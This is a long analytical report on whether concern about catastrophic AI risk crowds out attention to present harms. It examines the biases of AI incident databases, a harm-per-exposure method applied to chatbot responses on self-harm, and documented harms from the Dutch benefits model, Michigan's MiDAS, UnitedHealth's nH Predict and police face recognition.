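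In a 2007 study of about 5,000 natural disasters, Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found that the US government was less likely to send relief when a disaster happened during the Olympic Games. The Games have nothing to do with how much help the victims need, so the most plausible explanation is that they pushed the disaster out of the news. The Olympics finding is good evidence that displacement happens in newsrooms and can affect governments, though it concerns disasters and sport rather than two kinds of AI risk. Sudden events also have an advantage over slow harm in getting attention. In the same study, food shortages had to kill far more people than volcanic eruptions to get the same coverage.

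The break-ins of 2026 suited news coverage because they had dates and culprits. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists five developments between September 8 and September 18 alone, including a resignation from Anthropic and Google's disclosure. A gradual fall in hiring of junior staff does not produce a similar series of dated events. But some of the same events can draw attention to wider harms. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, published in Current Affairs, uses the companies' own extinction warnings to argue against letting private firms hold so much power over the future.

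### Whether the warnings are marketing

Companies also have an interest in what people fear. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. This is a reasonable argument, since a product that could end the world sounds extremely powerful, which may appeal to investors. Müller and Spielkamp add that extinction doesn't threaten a company's present business model, because profits continue if the AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. A rule on discrimination or water use, by contrast, would cost money now. The warnings also give laboratories a say in the remedy. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) described the two companies as seeking to shape how AI is controlled.

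Several facts count against the view that people warn about AI for profit. Many of those who give the warnings, such as Soares, don't profit from AI and want to stop the companies. In Fortune in March 2026, a protester against Anthropic argued that building systems that could go rogue and kill people is criminal endangerment, and that prosecution should be considered. Employees have left well-paid jobs over the issue. Marcus thinks the claim that humanity may be gone in five years is absurd, yet he treats Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as a credible witness to what many people at those companies believe.

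The warnings are also poor advertising to the public. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. A company that wanted only to sell chatbots would be unlikely to choose this message, but a company might choose it if it wanted rules that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

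On this evidence, the fear is mostly sincere, and the remedies the companies prefer reflect their interests. One check is whether a company supports binding rules that would burden it more than its competitors. A warning can be true whatever its motive, and a sincere warning can displace other concerns as easily as a cynical one.

Critics and campaigners have interests too. *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands* (Zitron, 2026) opens with an offer of a $70-a-year subscription to a newsletter that attacks the AI industry. Organisations compete for grants and publicity whether they work on present harms or catastrophic risks. Transformer has reported on a bootcamp where the AI safety movement trains social media influencers to tell a wider audience about existential risk.

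### Tests for legislators and funders

A field experiment could settle much of the question about legislators. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, enough to compare several groups. A researcher could offer randomly chosen offices a briefing on loss of control, a briefing on discrimination by hiring software, or neither, and then count the bills they sponsor and the questions they ask in hearings over the next year. If concern about loss of control displaces other concerns, offices briefed on it should do less about discrimination than offices that had no briefing. If they did as much or more, that would count against the displacement argument.

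A cheaper test uses existing records to compare changes in attention before and after a surprise such as OpenAI's disclosure of July 21, 2026. Suppose committees' time on AI discrimination fell from 10 hours a month to 8, while their time on housing discrimination, which the disclosure didn't affect, fell from 10 to 9. AI discrimination lost one more hour a month than housing discrimination did, and that hour is the estimated displacement. This works only if the two subjects would otherwise have followed the same trend, so the researcher would need several years of earlier data and would have to allow for the midterm elections. Total hours of AI hearings would not be enough, because the time added for loss of control might come from farm policy rather than AI discrimination.

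Testing for displacement among funders requires estimating what each foundation would have funded otherwise. A researcher could follow the same foundations for several years and check whether those that began to fund work on catastrophic risk cut their grants for present harms more than similar foundations that didn't. Rejected applications would also help, especially if they came with the reviewers' scores. If applications on discrimination began to fail with scores that used to win a grant, and only at foundations that had started funding work on catastrophic risk, that would be strong evidence of displacement. For new donors, a researcher could instead ask, before they choose a cause, what they would fund if AI safety were not an option.

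## How to count recorded AI harms and adjust for use

Comparing attention with harm also requires estimating each risk's share of harm. The usual source is an incident database, a public collection of AI incidents drawn mostly from news reports. These databases are useful for finding examples but poor for estimating totals, because they depend on what journalists report. Their counts can also rise as more people use AI, even if each use becomes safer.

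### Three databases

Researchers mostly use three databases: the AI Incident Database (AIID), AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combined all three and represented each of the 9,705 entries with one media article.

| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
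|---|---|---|---|
| How entries arrive | Volunteers submit reports and editors check them | Editors select cases | Software groups news articles and language models classify them |
| What counts | An alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Incidents and controversies, including some about simpler algorithms and automation | Incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could |
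| Size in 2026 | About 1,600 incidents at the end of July | More than 2,000 | About 19,500 incidents and hazards in early December |

The OECD's figure is so much larger mainly because of how the monitor works. It gained about 245 entries between late November and early December, while AIID added 148 in the three months from May to July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). AIID depends on people to send in stories they notice. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of its submissions, mostly articles they had come across.

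The OECD monitor, by contrast, overcounts incidents. It processes news in four-day windows, so a later article about the same incident may become a new entry. Coverage of a death, for example, often resumes months later when the family sues. The monitor also picks up general articles about trends. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matching entries, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

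More than a third of the monitor's entries in mid-2026 were hazards, and the line between hazards and incidents is not always clear. One story that the monitor logged as an incident on December 1 combined a real breach of Canadian government systems with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. The Canadian breach also had its own entry that day.

Before counting incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues removed OECD entries in which no harm had occurred, merged duplicates across the three databases, and treated a harmful event and any later lawsuits as one incident. This left 9,001 incidents up to early September 2026, with 2,872 from AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from the OECD. That is probably the best current total for recorded incidents, but it is weak evidence of how many harms have occurred.

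### General-purpose models and other systems

None of the databases reliably separates general-purpose models from other systems. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses language models to classify AIID's records, comes closest. It attributes around half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voice or images, and the most common purpose is making deepfake videos.

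Incidents can also be counted by product name. The research team at Cybernews, a technology news site, found ChatGPT in 35 of AIID's incidents from 2025, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each, according to Voice&Data. CIOL gives that year's total as 346. These four general-purpose chatbots therefore appeared in 10% to 20% of incidents, depending on how many records named more than one of them. But most records named no system. If every unnamed system was a general-purpose model, such models would account for at least 60% of incidents.

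The share of recorded incidents attributed to general-purpose models depends on how the analyst codes two large groups: unnamed systems, and image, voice and video generators. A scammer might clone a voice with software built only for that, or make a fake photograph with a general-purpose chatbot, and the reporter may not name the tool. From the same records, an analyst would attribute at most about half of incidents to general-purpose models if they coded every media generator as specialised, and at least half if they coded all generative AI as general-purpose.

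Company names are especially often missing in cases of misuse, which make up 43% of Allmendinger and colleagues' incidents. Of those 3,828 incidents, 1,706 name no company that provided or deployed the system. A general-purpose model can also be built into another company's product, such as a companion app, and the record may then name only the company that sells the app.

A database's scope can determine how its records divide between generative AI and other systems. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) covers robots, vehicles and AI agents, which are systems that act through tools or delegated authority. It leaves out deepfakes and conventional classifiers that decide eligibility. Largely because of these rules, generative systems account for 441 of its 487 records (91%).

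Sorting by frontier status is harder still. A record that names only ChatGPT doesn't show whether the user had OpenAI's newest model or one that was two years old. Sorting by intent is more practical, because a news report usually describes what somebody did even if it doesn't name the software. In another MIT AI Risk Repository breakdown of the AIID records, people or systems caused the harm intentionally in 51% of incidents. That split can help people choose remedies, but it doesn't show whether frontier models get too much attention.

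### Six filters between a harm and its record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters a harm must pass to enter a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm and attribute it to AI. A record must survive and reach somebody who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fall within its scope.

The table applies the filters to two cases. In the first, from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. In the second, a hypothetical case from Mengesha and colleagues, a lender in a non-English-speaking country uses a model that gives people in certain postcodes worse credit scores.

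| Filter | False gun alarm | Biased credit scores |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Armed police handcuff the student | Each applicant sees only one refusal |
| Attribution | The alert came from the detector | A refusal looks like any other credit decision |
| Recording | A police response leaves records | The lender replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern |
| Disclosure | The story becomes public | No applicant has the money to pursue the case |
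| Capture | AIAAIC adds it | There is no news report to find |
| Scope | Wrongly detaining a student is plainly a harm | The harm would probably qualify, but no editor ever sees it |

A case reaches the database only if it passes all six filters, so the chances of passing each one multiply together. If a harm had an 80% chance at each filter, about 26% of cases would be recorded. If the chance were 40%, only 0.4% would be. Halving the chance at every filter reduces the recorded total by a factor of 64, so a harm with few records could still be far more common than one with many. Real filters don't have equal or independent odds, but small biases at each one can still produce a large bias in the total.

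Sudden, dramatic harms to articulate English speakers are more likely to be recorded, especially where AI's role is obvious and a regulator investigates. Slow or scattered harms are less likely to be recorded, as are harms to people who are poor or live far from the press. Secrecy can also hide severe cases, such as terrorism that a government keeps quiet for national security, so the bias doesn't always favour those who worry about catastrophe. In its roundup for February to April, the AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledged that its intake partly depends on which deepfake scams are prominent in the news.

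### Which harms to children drop out

Jiao and colleagues' study, published in October 2026, shows the effect of the filters on one group of victims, children. It covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have, 86% of them from the OECD monitor. Two researchers assigned each incident one harm to the child, one wider harm to society and one main cause. Their agreement on the type of harm was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, which by the usual standard supports only tentative conclusions.

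The researchers could identify a harm to the child in 1,219 incidents. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 of these, or 37%. Many involved images made by someone other than the child. In Almendralejo, Spain, for example, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of classmates into fake nudes, and the girls pictured had never used the app. Psychological harm was the main harm in 409 incidents, including 79 of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm.

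Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that sexualisation is a bigger problem than dependency on chatbots, gradual persuasion or long-term emotional trouble. Those harms build up in private and rarely produce an event that a journalist can report. A rough calculation shows how many cases could be missing. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 12% of US teenagers used AI companions for emotional support. That would be 2.4 million of the country's roughly 20 million teenagers. If one in a thousand of them became seriously dependent, there would be 2,400 cases, nearly twice as many as all the incidents in the study. Nobody knows the true rate, and it can't be worked out from the databases.

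Some types of harm had no records, including desensitisation and the air pollution, noise and water shortages that data centres might cause. Only two of the 1,331 incidents had an environmental harm as their main effect on society. A news story about children and AI is unlikely to mention a child who breathes exhaust from a data centre's generators.

The coding rules produced some of the gaps. "Anxiety / distress" also had no cases, but a separate code for emotional distress did. The researchers could record only one harm to the child per incident, so when a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, they recorded loss of life. The dependency that preceded the death appears only as part of the cause.

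Domino and Weedon complain that people treat risk as a property of the model. Jiao and colleagues traced only 196 incidents, or 15%, mainly to a technical failure or the model's own behaviour. They attributed 779 to the way organisations designed, deployed or governed the system, 297 to misuse, and 59 to the handling of data. The coders agreed less often about causes than about harms, but the 15% share is small enough to suggest that testing models alone would miss the causes of most recorded incidents.

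### Why news can't be checked against incidents

Recorded incidents come from the news, so it is circular to test for neglect by dividing a risk's share of news coverage by its share of recorded incidents. A result above 1 is therefore not good evidence that the risk gets too much attention, nor is a result below 1 good evidence that it gets too little.

An incident database built from press reports can hide the neglect an analyst is looking for. Suppose one kind of AI failure harms 100 people and another harms 1,000, but the press reports 50 cases of each, with one article per case. Each failure then has half the coverage and half the recorded incidents, so its share of coverage divided by its share of incidents is 1, and coverage seems proportionate. Dividing by its share of the true harm instead gives 5.5 for the rarer failure and 0.55 for the more common one.

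Trends in reported incidents can also reflect changes in news coverage. According to TIME, reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, while reports of harm from people's interactions with chatbots rose. Discrimination may have become rarer, or editors may have lost interest in it. If alarm about frontier models pushed stories about discrimination out of the news, the database would show fewer incidents of discrimination even if it were just as common as before.

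The count can also include warnings. The OECD monitor logged as hazards one of Anthropic's warnings about existential risk and a former OpenAI researcher's forecast that superintelligent AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values. If executives give more warnings, the number of hazards rises, and a journalist could then cite the increase as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous. Anyone who uses the monitor to measure harm should exclude hazards.

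Researchers can still use the databases to study news coverage, such as how many articles a typical wrongful arrest receives compared with a typical chatbot failure. The OECD describes its tool as a monitor of media discourse, and notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even as they get more coverage. Because that share compares incident coverage with all AI coverage rather than with AI use, it doesn't show whether AI has become safer to use.

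### Harm per exposure

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations, trips or decisions. Dividing harm by exposure shows whether a system has become more dangerous or is only being used by more people. Mengesha and colleagues borrow this idea from epidemiology, where researchers also work with incomplete reports and populations of uncertain size.

The method starts with a monitoring question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. For self-driving cars, the question might be how many crashes with injury or property damage occur per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year. To write the question, an analyst has to choose a denominator. In a case like Almendralejo, dividing the number of fake nudes by the number of app users would measure how often users abuse the app, while dividing the number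 of victims by the number of schoolgirls would measure a girl's risk of becoming a victim.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available. Mengesha and colleagues sort evidence into four tiers:

- Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash reports to a regulator.
- Tier 2 combines partial sources into an estimate. Incident databases supply a minimum for harm.
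- Tier 3 is a plausible range from experts.
- Tier 4 is no estimate. The analyst abstains if the experts can't agree or if the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom.

The result deserves only as much confidence as the weaker of the two estimates. Which of the four trajectories a case follows depends on whether exposure is rising or falling and whether harm per exposure is rising or falling.

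| | Harm per exposure rises | Harm per exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falls | Concentrating | Receding |

The method works especially well for self-driving cars. US companies reported 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, an increase of 90%. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles. Because the rate fell, the trajectory is mitigating even though the number of crashes rose.

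The labels describe only the direction in which a harm is changing. A mitigating harm can still be much larger than an escalating one, so an analyst shouldn't use the trajectories alone to set priorities.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' main case is conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know in how many of these conversations a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. This measure counts failed conversations, not deaths or injuries, and many of those conversations may have done no lasting damage.

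The databases were of little help. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated that these entries described two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Most of the increase came from two general reports, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Mengesha and colleagues therefore built a Tier 2 estimate, which relies heavily on figures for ChatGPT.

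| Figure for ChatGPT | How the estimate uses it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Applies it to all chatbots throughout 2024 and 2025 | OpenAI published it in October 2025 for ChatGPT alone, and it leaves out less explicit requests for help |
| Undesired responses: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, 8% from October | Treats them as failed conversations on every chatbot | OpenAI tested challenging conversations and published some results only as graphs or relative changes |
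| Weekly users: 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025, about 850 million in December 2025 | Fills in the other months with straight lines | Growth may have been uneven, and part of the series comes from a statistics website |

The estimate also assumes that users used ChatGPT's default model and that each user in crisis had one relevant conversation a week. According to other companies, about 18% of ChatGPT's users live in the United States, and ChatGPT's share of visits to the main chatbots fell from roughly 75% to 60%.

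The calculation for January 2024 starts with ChatGPT's 140 million users, of whom 18%, or about 25 million, were American. Dividing by ChatGPT's 75% share gives 34 million American users of all chatbots. At a rate of 0.15%, about 51,000 of them had a relevant conversation each week. The same steps give 243 million users and about 365,000 conversations a week by December 2025. Adding up the months gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

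In 2024, 60% of conversations failed, or 2.4 million. The failure rate fell during 2025, and about 4 million conversations failed that year, or about 33%. Failures therefore rose by about two-thirds while exposure tripled. Mengesha and colleagues classify this pattern as mitigating.

The fall in the rate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models. The number of users affects how much weight each month gets, but otherwise the number of conversations cancels out of the rate. If twice as many users had conversations about suicide, the failures and the total would both double, and the rate would stay the same.

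The weakest assumption is that other chatbots improved when ChatGPT did. About 6.9 million of the 2025 conversations took place after July, based on a rough reconstruction of the monthly figures. If 40% of them, or 2.8 million, were on other platforms whose failure rate stayed at 60%, those conversations would produce about 1.7 million failures instead of 0.3 million. The total number of failures for 2025 would rise to about 5.3 million, and the failure rate would be 44%.

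| Assumption | Failed in 2024 | Failed in 2025 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.4 of 4 million | 4 of 12 million | 60% to 33% |
| Other chatbots did not improve | 2.4 of 4 million | 5.3 of 12 million | 60% to 44% |
| 0.3% of users had such conversations in both years | 4.8 of 8 million | 8 of 24 million | 60% to 33% |
| 0.25% of users had them in 2024 and 0.15% in 2025 | 4 of 6.7 million | 4 of 12 million | 60% to 33% |

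The rate still falls under all of these changes, but total harm does not always grow. If the share of users who discussed suicide with a chatbot was above 0.25% in 2024, failures fell in 2025. OpenAI's figure from October 2025 can't rule that out. Alternatively, the share may have risen as people got used to confiding in chatbots, in which case failures grew faster than the published estimate.

Yearly totals also don't show that failures rose and then fell. On the published assumptions, about 31,000 conversations a week failed in January 2024. The number peaked at roughly 140,000 in July 2025 and fell to about 29,000 by December, slightly below its starting level, even though seven times as many people were using chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period. In early 2026, a campaigner could have said truthfully that failures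 had grown by two-thirds in a year, and OpenAI could have replied, also truthfully, that they had fallen by about 80% from their July peak.

Mengesha and colleagues give the mitigating label a weight of only 59%, with 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating. They assume that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and that these errors are independent. But they calculated harm from exposure, so an error in the number of users affects both and largely cancels out. They therefore probably allowed too much for errors in user numbers when they arrived at 59%. They don't specifically model the possibility that OpenAI's tests overstate the improvement, which could happen if models do worse in the very long conversations that preceded several deaths.

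This case supports both sides of the argument about frontier models. Newer models did much better on the same kind of conversation, which suggests that a frontier developer's work can reduce an everyday harm. But because so many people use these products, there were still millions of failures, and the number stayed high for most of 2025 until OpenAI changed the model. A lower failure rate also doesn't mean that the worst cases have become milder. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the upper limit of severity is rising, from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025.

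A full account would also subtract the harm that chatbots prevent. Based on the published figures, chatbots gave a desirable response in about 8 million conversations in 2025, and some of those users may have had nobody else to talk to. The estimate doesn't show what would have happened to them without a chatbot.

### Cyberattacks and deepfake scams

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. Verizon's yearly reports recorded 117 breaches at such firms in the first period and 50 in the second, but breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The drop at large firms probably reflects changes in who supplied data to Verizon. Attackers also don't announce whether they used AI, and many failed attacks leave no public trace, so there is no usable count of attempts.

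Deepfake investment scams were unclassifiable for similar reasons. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but victims often can't tell whether a scammer used it. Older surveys also suggest that only about one fraud victim in twenty complains to an official body or the Better Business Bureau. AIID's 21 matching entries for 2025 described from 23 to 970,166 harms. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that scam attempts grew faster than losses, which would make the trajectory mitigating, but they had no reliable count of attempts. Also unclassifiable were wrongful arrests after a false face match, a harm from specialised systems.

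The method therefore works best for accidents and failures in products with usage data. It works badly when people cause harm on purpose, as they do in about half of the incidents in AIID and in some of the dangers that most worry frontier developers. It can't be used to assess a catastrophe that hasn't happened, because there are no cases to divide by exposure. A low or missing incident count is weak evidence against either a hidden everyday harm or a future disaster.

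Companies hold better data on some of these questions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect detailed records of failures in their own systems but have little incentive to share some of what they find. OpenAI's single figure of 0.15% was enough for a rough national estimate. As of May 2026, Google had not published an equivalent for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

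## Harms from everyday AI systems outside the frontier

Court cases and official inquiries document some AI harms much better than incident databases do. Databases built from news reports tend to capture sudden events. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents. An inquiry can go through an agency's files years later and count people whose cases never made the news. Most of the systems in the best-documented cases are far simpler than frontier models, and some barely qualify as AI.

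### Benefit decisions in the Netherlands and Michigan

The Dutch government reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for households on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the final amount later, so some parents always owe money back. In 2013 the tax authority began to use a risk classification model, which scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how a high score could ruin a family:

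1. The model scored each applicant. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and people without it received higher scores.
2. After a high score, the authority suspended payments and passed the file to an official, who couldn't see what had produced the score.
3. The official asked the parents for more evidence that they were entitled to the money. Parents who asked what was missing often got no answer.
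4. A missing signature or a late contribution to the fees could cost the family everything it had received, often tens of thousands of euros.
5. If parents labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let them repay in instalments.

The authority also had a financial motive, because it had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection.

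By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation over the benefits scandal and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Aanbieding Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). It awarded each victim at least €30,000 and about €40,400 on average, or roughly €1.8 billion in all. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not really victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The minister responsible rejected that figure in the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The minister said the old mailing records highlighted in NRC's story show only that the authority sent a standard letter, not how the parents responded. The minister also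 refused to reassess everyone, so the number of victims is likely to remain in dispute.

Not all of the 43,753 were victims of an algorithm, even if the tax authority wronged every one of them. The minister's letter lists five criteria for deciding whether officials had treated a parent with prejudice, such as stopping payments without looking at the individual case. None of them concerns whether the model had selected the family. The wrongful accusations also began in 2004, nine years before the model. Amnesty International, which wrote its report about the model, calls it a small but important part of the scandal and puts much of the blame on harsh rules. The model's share of the harm is therefore unknown. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, but the model's role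 in these removals is also uncertain, since some of the families may have had other troubles.

The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. A second fine of €3.7 million was for a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). Compensation has been slower. The ministry expects about 26,000 claims for further damage, and says that the committee originally in charge would have needed another ten to twenty years to clear its queue. By the end of 2025 the government had paid €59 million in penalties for missing its own deadlines, and in June 2026 the country's highest administrative court concluded that such penalties no longer worked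 as an incentive. The government still aims to finish by the end of 2027. In its annual report for 2023, the data protection authority wrote that "very little has changed" in how government uses algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

Dutch officials reviewed the applications the model had flagged, but Michigan's unemployment agency removed that step. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), and it wanted to recover money from people who had claimed too much. Its $52 million system, MiDAS, compared claimants' reports with employers' records and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. In some cases it spread a person's wages evenly over three months, so someone who worked for six weeks and then lost the job appeared to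 have been earning while on benefits. The system sent flagged claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't reply in time, it found them guilty of fraud and demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. The state later acknowledged that no human had checked the findings and that the fines were automatic, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

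Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015, and that an initial state review found that 93% of the cases it examined were wrong. That rate may not hold for the remaining cases, because the review may have started with the worst ones. The best figure for the number of people accused is about 40,000, which the state has acknowledged.

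Far fewer received a share of the $20 million that the State of Michigan (2022) agreed to pay for seizing people's property without due process. The settlement covered only people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after March 9, 2015. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, about 8,100 people were eligible, which works out to about $2,500 each before legal fees. When the judge gave final approval in January 2024, after the claimants had waited almost nine years, he congratulated the lawyers on recovering "100 percent" or better for those they could represent, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). A separate settlement in 2017 had required the agency to notify people of an accusation and give them time to respond.

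### Health insurance claims

The parties in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, a large US health insurer, still dispute the basic facts. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In November 2023, former patients and relatives of deceased patients sued, alleging that the company used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment to cut off payment. The health news outlet STAT had reported that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, UnitedHealth says the tool only helps families and providers plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

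There seems to be no reliable count of affected patients. A Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). That fits the patients' account, but an insurer can also deny more claims by tightening its rules, with or without new software. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appealed and more than 90% of appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is not the error rate for all denials. If these figures are roughly right, though, many patients gave up care that an appeal would have restored.

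The patients' surviving claims have little to do with AI. Federal law overrode several of their state-law claims, which left the argument that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, because it had stated in its own documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company rewarded the staff who used it. UnitedHealth doesn't have to produce the program's data, rules or source code, so the patients could win without anyone outside the company learning how accurate the predictions are.

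In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, the patients also argue that customers paid too much for their plans because of how the insurer used the tool. They have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. The case should be ready for trial in about December 2027, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). Many of those affected are elderly and ill, and the lead plaintiff is the estate of someone who has already died.

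### Face recognition in policing

A police facial recognition search usually starts with a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera. The software compares it with a database and returns the most similar faces. If the suspect isn't in the database, it may still return somebody, and that person will tend to look like the suspect. Police then put the match in a photo line-up beside people who look less like the suspect, and the witness picks the match. The witness's choice looks like independent confirmation, even though it resulted from the software's mistake. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind.

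*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), put the number of known wrongful arrests in the United States at 15 in June 2026. The total is now at least 16, because the ten states on the ACLU's list don't include Kentucky, where Florence police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank.

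The true number could be much higher, because some suspects may have pleaded guilty, or seen the charges dropped, without learning that police had found them through face recognition. Security staff at a military base in Oklahoma detained Kimberlee Williams in June 2021 on warrants from Maryland, a state she had never visited, and she spent six months in jail. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the suspect to an email list, where someone ran it through face recognition software and replied with her name. The investigator told one police force that software had made the match, but told two others only that someone had "recognized" her. Yu and Wessler, who both work for the ACLU, say police then concealed the search from the court that issued the warrant. Her case became widely known only about five years later.

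There is also no reliable total to compare these cases with, because most police forces don't publish how many searches they run or how many arrests follow. Sixteen cases since 2019, in a country with millions of arrests a year, could mean that such mistakes are rare or that people rarely discover them. The mistakes do grave harm to the people arrested. Jacksonville police wrongly arrested a North Carolina man who spent three months in jail and lost his job, home and custody of his children. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, put the financial cost at $45,000.

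Most people known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match are Black, and tests have repeatedly found more false matches for people of colour. The best algorithms now show very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Better software would help, but a basic check could have prevented several of these arrests. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. In January 2026, an officer in Reno, Nevada, testified that an arrest he made should never have happened because he had nothing to corroborate the match, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

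Lawsuits have led to payouts and some new rules. A Louisiana sheriff's office paid $200,000 to Randal Reid, who had spent nearly a week in jail, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. A settlement in Detroit bars officers from asking for a warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up, and Indiana has enacted a similar rule. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using the technology. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky went further than most policies do, ruling in Osorio's case that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. He also refused, for now, to shield the detective from personal liability. The detective's department already had a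 policy of treating matches only as leads, but it did not prevent the arrest.

### Driver assistance

Driver-assistance software steers, brakes and keeps its distance from other cars while a human watches the road. As the software improves, drivers tend to pay less attention, so they may have only a few seconds to notice when it fails to stop for a parked fire engine. Self-driving cars such as Waymo's are a different technology and have no human driver to blame.

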